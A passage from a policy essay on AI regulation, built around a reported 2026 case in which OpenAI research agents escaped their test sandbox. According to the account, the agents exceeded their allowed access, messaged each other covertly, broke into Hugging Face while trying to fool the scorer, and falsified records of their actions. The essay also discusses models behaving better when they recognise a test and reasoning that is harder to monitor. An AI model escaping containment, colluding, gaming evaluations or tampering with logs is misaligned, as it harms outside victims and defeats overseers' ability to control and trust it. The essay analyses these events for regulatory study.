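Concern about power highlights how often governments exempt themselves under the other approaches. The EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. The Bridgetown summit also left military uses off its agenda, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Access Now's *AI Action Summit*, a joint statement, instead calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for choosing and attacking military targets. If an officer accepts a bad recommendation from a missile system and it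 hits the wrong family, there may be no alignment problem for an engineer to fix.

This also makes the state an awkward remedy for corporate power. Spielkamp wants governments to punish executives, which requires strong governments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government can use that strength against its own citizens once it no longer needs them. Courts, elections and a free press would have to limit the government's power while it restrained the companies.

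Critics who focus on power have less to offer when a system acts against its owner's wishes. OpenAI wanted its models to score well on a hacking test, but not by breaking into another company. Dignum is right that people gave the agents their computing power and are responsible for the result. Establishing responsibility can help a court assign blame, but engineers still need to know how to build a test environment that the next model can't escape. Spielkamp compares AI to nuclear weapons, which have brought humanity close to disaster several times without anyone blaming the weapons. The comparison is limited because nuclear weapons don't try to escape their containment.

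Penalties could still help by making companies spend more on containment, or wait to train a dangerous model until they know how to contain it. That works for accidents after which victims can still sue and courts can still hear the case. If people permanently lost control of a much more capable system, a judgment against its developer would come too late.

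## Which of the remaining risks can rules reach?

A court judgment comes too late for an accident that people can't recover from, so the rules that matter most are those that apply before it happens. To work, these rules have to cover the right model at the right time, and somebody has to know what the rules should require.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found that technical safeguards were improving. It had become harder to trick a model into a harmful answer, but users could still sometimes get one by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers had made models less likely to invent facts or write faulty code, but the models were still not reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. Bengio and colleagues also judged that the systems of late 2025 were not capable enough to escape everyone's control for good.

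Five months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) put it more bluntly in its preliminary report, writing that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Nobody can scientifically guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and there is growing evidence of agents that don't. The Panel also warned that interactions between agents could create new risks, including collusion. When it published the report on 1 July 2026, agents at OpenAI had been exchanging messages without permission for about seven weeks, and ten days later they broke into Hugging Face.

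The two assessments agree partly because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN Panel, and at least two other Panel members were senior advisers to the earlier report. But OpenAI's own account of what happened in July supports their main conclusion.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents running on these models were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. Some found ways to do both and left each other messages in a shared internal service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not realise how significant it was. In early July the agents' activity crashed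 the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks set up a new message board on 8 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged in under a week. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and obtained some private data.

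Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring first flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for the answers to the test, as some early accounts had said. The agents thought the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. In their written reasoning, many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and joined it anyway, while a few refused.

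Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigation did not cover the earlier escapes during training, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what happened inside the company in May and June.

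ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers documented part of that period by examining DseWiki, a German website that software developers edit together. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to the site. The agents used it as a noticeboard, and some probed it for security flaws.

Other companies found similar problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and they got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points. Meta blamed its incident on an outside evaluator that had mistakenly given a model internet access. Both companies'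 incidents could have been prevented with more careful setup. OpenAI's was harder to prevent because its agents found unknown flaws in the test environment.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a model before release?

OpenAI never intended to sell the model that did most of the damage, which makes the EU AI Act difficult to apply. Under Article 2(8), as Apollo Research quotes it, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Without an exemption like this, a student's experiment could require legal paperwork.

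The Act does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. But it uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the phrase probably doesn't cover an agent that escapes from a lab.

The law is less clear once a company has finished testing a model and starts using it for its own work, for example to write code or help build the next model. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, including for its "own use in the Union", so it might cover an internal coding assistant that OpenAI's staff use in a European office. The corresponding provision for general-purpose models, however, mentions only placing them on the market.

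Pistillo proposes reading the Act as applying to internal use unless a company has developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research and development. This would close much of the gap, but a company would have an obvious argument that the exception covers using a model to automate its own AI research, which is one of the internal uses that most worry safety researchers.

The Act's preamble doesn't settle the matter. Recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that models with systemic risk always be subject to the relevant obligations, but then excludes models that developers use for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

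For a model that a company intends to sell, the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole life, including during development. This creates a strange incentive, since a company that decides a model is too dangerous to release and keeps it for internal use may face fewer European rules than if it had prepared a safer model for sale.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complicates OpenAI's position. Agents running on it reproduced part of the attack and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the argument that OpenAI had duties under the Act is much stronger.

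*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. According to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, experts think the Act doesn't cover these tests, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's reading would make sense as policy, since a German website suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale in Germany. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), because the exemption depends on the stage a model has reached, not on where it does harm.

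Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law was in force in July, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. But SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in like this one would probably fall below that threshold, even though the law covers the right stage of a model's life.

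### What OpenAI had to report

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) points out that providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty. Article 55 doesn't require the provider to tell the victim, although OpenAI did notify Hugging Face.

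If the duty applied, OpenAI met the first deadline or came close. It made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July, and the Code's five-day deadline gave it until 25 July. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. However, an informal briefing may not count as a formal report.

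*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. Companies already seem to treat similar cases differently. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, but would not say when. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and the law doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be to require one.

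Even a clear duty to report serious harm would have applied too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, 46 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's account, the agents did nothing before the break-in that would obviously count as a serious incident.

A duty to report near misses could have given the AI Office more than six weeks' warning. It would need a narrow trigger, because models cheat on tests so often that reporting every case would overwhelm the officials. Unauthorised internet access by an agent would be a reasonable trigger. The duty would also have to apply to unreleased models, and it would help only if the team that noticed the problem told someone who understood what it meant. OpenAI says its staff failed to do this in May.

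### When developers leave a fix unused

OpenAI already had safeguards that could have made the attack much less likely. It used them on the products it sold but not on these tests, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do without them.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

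The company made these estimates itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them. The estimate for the monitors assumes the system the company had in August, after it had studied the attack. But even a much worse monitor would have been better than none for tests that launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks.

A legal duty works best for this kind of problem, where the developer has a fix and knows how to use it, and a law can describe it precisely enough for an inspector to check. OpenAI's new internal rules could almost serve as a first draft of such a law. They require monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a training run or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

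No rule in force in July required this. The Code came closest, because it calls for companies to manage risks throughout development, but it may not have applied to the research model, and it leaves companies to decide which risks are acceptable. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone until its enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after the incident became public (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The White House Accord came two months later. Existing rules therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, although a rule requiring the safeguards OpenAI already had might have.

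But a hundredfold improvement doesn't make an incident impossible when a company runs so many agents. Suppose it launches 20,000 agents and one in 100 would try to break out:

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 attempts

If the safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, this falls to two:

20,000 × 0.0001 = 2 attempts

Two attempts are much easier to contain than 200, but one may be enough, since the first of OpenAI's agents to find a way out told the others how.

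### When nobody has a fix

The safeguards would have restrained the agents without changing why they behaved as they did. OpenAI found four patterns behind the attack. The agents cheated to get a higher score, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. OpenAI says training may have made the cheating worse, because it rewarded agents that had succeeded by probing the limits of their environment. The company is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken, but this is still research and may not work. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

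A legislature can't order someone to discover a solution. According to the UN Panel, nobody can guarantee that an agent will never break out, so no developer could honestly comply with a law that required this guarantee, and the law would amount to a ban. Legislators can instead forbid such agents openly, delay them or require developers to contain them.

A ban gives the most protection if people obey it, but much depends on what it forbids. A ban on testing models for hacking skills would have prevented this incident, but it would also have left developers ignorant of what their models can do. A ban on training such capable models would avoid that problem but require giving up much more. A delay would sacrifice less, but it helps only if researchers make progress in the meantime.

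Containment is the easiest of the three to require now, but the July attack shows how it can fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents combined several flaws that its engineers hadn't known about. A containment rule also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, agents had falsified small parts, such as which command they had run.

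OpenAI's monitors work as well as they do because the agents did not seem to try to disguise their written reasoning. If later models learn to disguise it, a company could follow a monitoring rule perfectly and see nothing wrong. A containment rule therefore needs regular revision as models improve, and it probably also needs to require developers to stop when they can no longer show that containment works.

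### When other people's models lack the fix

No single government's rules reach every developer. According to the UN Panel, organisations in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States and China could therefore directly regulate the developers of 94 of these 107 models, or about 88%, if they chose to.

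Other governments mostly have to rely on controlling access to their markets, as the EU does. Under the EU AI Act, companies outside the EU must in some cases appoint a representative inside it. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, stresses that this representative has to do more than forward letters. The requirement gives regulators someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't help much when an American company's AI agents damage a German website during training and the company never puts the model on sale.

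Open-weight models are harder to regulate because developers give up most of their control when they publish the weights. The UN Panel rated developers' ability to prevent misuse as "Maximum but currently insufficient" for models whose weights stay private and "Almost none" for open-weight models.

The best time to apply a rule to an open-weight model is before anyone can download it. The EU AI Act does this to some extent, since it doesn't exempt open-weight models with systemic risk from its safety duties. A good test before release would include a version deliberately retrained to remove its refusals, since a criminal would probably use that version. If the developer finds a danger after release, the Commission can make it withdraw the model, but other people will still have copies, and most of those who modify them won't have a provider's duties.

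Banning open weights altogether would take away substantial benefits. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' data there, and the developer cannot later cut off its access. The Panel considers this an advantage for countries that otherwise depend on foreign companies. A strict test for the few most capable models would preserve most of these benefits, but a government would have to be willing to block the release of a model that failed.

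Rules for closed models can still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for a while. In late 2025 the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous capability that closed developers guarded well might take roughly that long to become widely available. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities "soon".

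Governments could use the time to make likely targets harder to attack. Bengio and colleagues list stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and better emergency response among the ways to limit damage when safeguards fail, though they don't recommend any particular policy. A rule that makes hospitals and banks repair known flaws protects them from attacks that use those flaws, whichever model the attacker has. It won't protect them from flaws nobody has found yet, but weak passwords and unprotected entry points were enough to start the Anthropic incidents.

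### When the owner wants the harm

Most safety rules assume that the developer and the user want the system to be safe, but someone who makes sexual deepfakes does not. The UN Panel says that the vast majority of targets of deepfake pornography are women, and that these attacks, which sometimes single out female journalists, can discourage people from taking part in public life.

Here governments need to ban the conduct or the product, as the EU's new bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material do. The bans give regulators a clear reason to act against a company that sells a tool for making this material. They will do less about an anonymous user running an open-weight image generator at home, because the police have to find that person first.

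Some cases are less clear because a company can profit from behavior that causes harm it doesn't want. The UN Panel notes that researchers have linked sycophantic chatbots to several severe mental health incidents and some deaths. People tend to like being agreed with, so sycophancy can keep customers coming back, which many companies want. Developers can already reduce sycophancy, so a duty to measure and limit it could help even if a company would prefer not to know the result.

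Rules have the least effect on a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens, because that government writes the laws. The EU AI Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. International limits could help if states accepted them. IISD reports that at the Global Dialogue in July, Guterres named "red lines" as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. But a state that plans to cross a red line can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign it and hide what it is doing.

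The table compares the EU AI Act with the main proposals made at the UN or addressed to it, including the Bridgetown framework and the Call for Control.

| Why the risk remains | What the EU AI Act does | What UN proposals would do | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a fix | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks; under the Code, they must hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable | Develop shared tests and bring states together when models cross dangerous thresholds | Companies choose their own limits, and research models that stay in-house may be exempt |
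| Developers leave a fix unused | Requires evaluations, adequate security and reports of serious incidents | Set common minimum standards and encourage independent evaluation | Unreleased models, near misses and safeguards that no standard yet requires |
| Other people's models lack the fix | Applies the same safety duties to open-weight models with systemic risk on the EU market | Share incident reports and help countries that lack expertise | Copies already downloaded, smaller models and developers that avoid the EU |
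| The owner wants the harm | Bans some uses but excludes military and national security systems | Agree on red lines and a treaty on autonomous weapons | Criminals whom the police can't find and states that refuse limits |

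## Can regulators check and enforce the rules?

Even a rule that covers the right model at the right time does little unless a regulator can tell whether the developer is following it. The regulator has to measure the danger, get access to the model, employ people who understand what they find, and be willing to punish a company that breaks the rule. Most of the evidence comes from the EU, because the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for frontier developers since August 2026.

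### What a passed test proves

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In one experimental run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025, the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera they can see. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test:

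measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 4.9%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure about 4%. If it recognises 50%, roughly the share that Rodriguez reported for OpenAI's Astra, they will measure 2.5%. The model would then meet a legal limit of 3%, even though its behaviour in use had not improved. Real models probably don't behave perfectly in every test they recognise, so the error would usually be smaller.

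Evaluators can partly correct for the problem by reading a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes remarks that the task looks like a test. But OpenAI said in 2026 that a new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If that continues, evaluators will find it harder to spot misbehaviour and to tell how many tests the model recognised.

The European Commission called a special meeting of the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and whether people can still monitor models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

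Rules based on tests are therefore better at catching dangerous models than at confirming that a model is safe. If a model helps with a nerve-gas recipe in a test, it can probably do so outside one, so a law can reasonably require the developer to hold the model back. If the model refuses, the regulator learns much less, because the model may recognise an official test even with the company's logging switched off. Records of how a model behaves with real customers would help more, but they are available only after release.

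### Getting hold of the model

On paper, the AI Office can see almost anything it wants, including a model's weights. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before an evaluation or an order (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that signed the Code of Practice will get more trust, and the others should expect more requests for information. Meta, which refused to sign, should therefore get more requests than Google, which signed.

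Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed European governments in the spring of 2026, has been the biggest test of this access. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the EU waited months to test it because of US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* An EU official admitted anonymously that this could happen again.

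The AI Office's new powers don't remove that obstacle, because a European fine that can make an unwilling company cooperate still can't make the US government lift an export order. A company facing both could break American law, pay the fine, or keep the model out of Europe. The US government is most likely to control exports of the most dangerous models, so European access to them may depend on its consent.

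The AI Office gets most of its information from companies' own accounts of their compute, tests and risks. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk, the groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like compute and evaluation results.

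Other regulators also rely on self-declaration. Drug companies run most of their own trials, and taxpayers report their own income. Those systems work reasonably well because the authority can inspect the raw data, does so often enough to deter false reports, and has other sources to compare it with. The AI Office has the power to inspect. To find other sources, it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. In July, over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a public statement about the pace of development, so some of them might well use the whistleblower channel.

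But a company can declare only what it knows. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack supports her claim. Honest declarations would not have revealed the attack any sooner, but an inspector who read the agents' messages in June might have noticed warning signs.

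### How many people the AI Office has

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for stronger enforcement, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times as many.

Agence Europe gave a similar count earlier in 2026, reporting that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people in July to monitor AI companies. If they all joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, less than half the target. But in October The New Indian Express put the whole office at around 125, fewer than the 140 reported before the expansion, so the totals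 probably don't all include the same people.

Whether 36 is enough depends on how many companies they have to watch. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. That works out at between two and seven officials per provider:

36 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.4

36 ÷ 5 ≈ 7.2

Two people can't evaluate everything a leading laboratory releases, but seven might manage a serious inspection, especially with help. The six-day investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt suggests that a few skilled people with good access can do more than a large staff reading company reports. However, OpenAI had invited them, and an uninvited inspector might get less help.

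The office can also get outside help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom it appointed as its lead scientific adviser, and from the 60 experts on the scientific panel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Most of the experts work in academia and serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The AI Office competes for them with the companies, Britain's institute and non-profits such as METR, so it won't reach 160 quickly with money alone.

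The 2026 Omnibus also gave the AI Office more work, making it responsible for many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Every task it takes on leaves fewer people to check whether a model is dangerous. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and they are also behind. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would act as their single point of contact, though this was due the previous August. The delay matters more for hiring software than for frontier models.

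Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the law correctly anticipated rogue agents but that the AI Office is far too small for the risks. He wants the Commission to guarantee the office technical staff, political backing and operational independence.

### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission first used its new powers about three weeks after it received them, when it sent developers formal requests for information. It almost certainly sent them on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, and the 24th was the Monday of the week in which Virkkunen told Euractiv about the requests. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak (2026) and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler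 leurs pratiques de sécurité* both reported the requests on 26 August.

The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, these requests concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The Commission asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, so the total overstates the size of the safety effort. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

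The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after public release. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the Commission had also asked about security in the places where models run.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying, according to Euractiv. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that every company replied, so the Commission didn't have to do either.

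On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. Benifei was right that the reporting system had gaps, though he seems to have been wrong when he complained in the summer that the EU found out about the Hugging Face hack from a company blog. Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before going public.

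The November questions were sensible, but they came more than three months after the hack and went to only two companies. Google had disclosed in September that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing passwords (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies had also had incidents.

In October, some reports said the Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later, so the October reports probably referred to the exchange of questions and documents. By early December the Commission had not publicly announced a compulsory evaluation under the Act, an order to restrict a model or a fine against a model provider.

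#### Slow, or unwilling?

Four months is a short time for a regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within four months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but it fined nobody in the first year. It issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Compared with that record, the AI Office is only slightly behind, and it has fewer staff than the platform team had.

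It also started with a more serious incident. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027. Before August, SaferAI and other groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early and focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Uuk reports that the later open letter called for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, market removal and fines.

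American pressure could explain some of the caution. When the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most frontier developers are American, so nearly any large fine under the AI Act would invite the same response, perhaps including tariffs on unrelated goods such as European cars. Officials deciding whether to fine a company like OpenAI also have reason to consider the risk to themselves. After the fine on X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country.

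But the threats don't always work, since the Commission announced the Google fine despite them. The Commission also would not be alone in pursuing a case about rogue agents, since Virkkunen says several US states are investigating too. A simpler reason for delay is that the Commission could lose in court. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that the Act can cover a loss of control during testing, but a court might disagree because of the research exemption. Losing its first big case on that point would damage the Commission more than waiting a few months to collect evidence.

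Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether it has only asked questions out of legal caution or out of fear of Washington. It will be easier to tell when officials have a case that doesn't depend on the research exemption, such as a company with a model on the European market skipping the required outside evaluation. If the Commission still only asks questions in such a case, legal doubts won't explain its restraint.

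### Have the rules changed what companies do?

A company that meets the Code's requirements may already have been doing the same things. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at this in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft, from March 2025. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

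This is good evidence that the Code's drafters largely wrote down what the industry already claimed to do, but weaker evidence of what companies did. A passage can be relevant to a measure and still commit a company to much less than the measure requires, and a company may not have kept the promises in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues say they were not judging legal compliance.

The timing also makes it hard to credit the law for companies' safety practices, since Anthropic introduced its safety framework and ASL-3 safeguards before the EU's duties applied. Still, companies had known since 2023 that rules were coming and may have adopted some practices early because of them.

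#### What the ratings say

In a later study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues used a stricter standard. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a lot by learning from one another.

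Hardly any of the frameworks put numbers on how much risk the company would tolerate, said clearly at what capability it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks. The Code asks signatories for measurable limits and open-ended testing, and by the time the study came out, in December 2025, its duties had applied for four months. Either companies were slow to comply or they had put the details in documents that only the AI Office sees, because the Code requires them to publish no more than a summary. (Several of the graders work for SaferAI, which campaigns for enforcement, but they published their criteria, so readers can check the marks.)

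The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence on matters such as risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling much more capable AI, and marks each company on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4. The institute published one edition in July 2025, just before the EU's duties began, and another that December, allowing a rough before-and-after comparison.

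| Company | Signed the Code? | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.31 | +0.21 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 1.23 | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.10 | +0.04 |
| Zhipu | No | 0.62 | 1.12 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 1.02 | +0.65 |

The best grade in December was a C+. The four companies that had signed the Code's safety chapter improved by about 0.13 on average, compared with about 0.40 for the three that had not signed. If the Code were the main cause of improvement, the signatories should have improved more.

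That doesn't show that the Code failed. The two Chinese companies started near the bottom, where improvement is easier. The institute used 33 indicators in July and 35 in December, so small changes may mean nothing. Companies outside the Code also have legal duties under the Act if they sell in Europe. Both editions, like the two studies by Stelling and her colleagues, came out before the Commission could fine anyone, so they can only show what companies did while their duties carried no penalty.

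#### What only the law required

The law's effect should be easiest to see where companies had little reason to act without it. Before the Act, a developer that lost control of an agent in Europe did not have to report the incident to any EU office. OpenAI and Anthropic now file incident reports with the AI Office, probably because of the law, though both also published their own accounts. Regnier says the Act has already forced companies to hand over information, though he wouldn't give details. Constantin adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had first provided documents voluntarily and that the AI Office, according to Euronews, found them insufficient. In that case at least, the legal power was meant to get the Commission information that the companies had not volunteered.

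A law can also stop companies from weakening their safety commitments, because a company can't delete a duty from the Code the way Anthropic deleted its pause pledge from its own policy. But no company is publicly known to have held back a model because of the Code yet, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed its pauses in 2026 to a European order.

The duty to publish a summary of training data is the best test of enforcement so far, because developers mostly kept that information to themselves before the Act required it. A year after the duty began, many had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv. Some still had time, since models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies also have more reason to resist this duty than most safety duties, because copyright owners can use a detailed summary to sue. Even so, enough summaries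 were missing or inadequate that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies. If those companies publish proper summaries over the next few months, after mostly ignoring the rule for a year, the most likely reason will be the threat of a fine.

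## Will rival states accept limits that can be verified?

The threat of a fine may persuade a company that wants to keep selling in Europe to follow EU rules, but nobody can fine the United States or China for letting their developers skip safety work. A limit on both countries would last only if each government preferred it to an AI race and could check that the other was complying.

### Why rivals cut safety when both would prefer more

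Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. The competing teams can be companies or countries, and three quantities describe them:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI.
- The safety level runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster, if that team finishes first.
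- Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score finishes first:

score = capability − safety level

The subtraction reflects the assumption that precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity.

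Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The weaker one can still win if it sets its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the leader's lead in capability. Before doing so, it compares two values:

overtaking ≈ leader's safety − lead

losing = leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

Overtaking is worth more whenever the leader's safety multiplied by enmity exceeds the lead. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which its rival gains nothing by overtaking:

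leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

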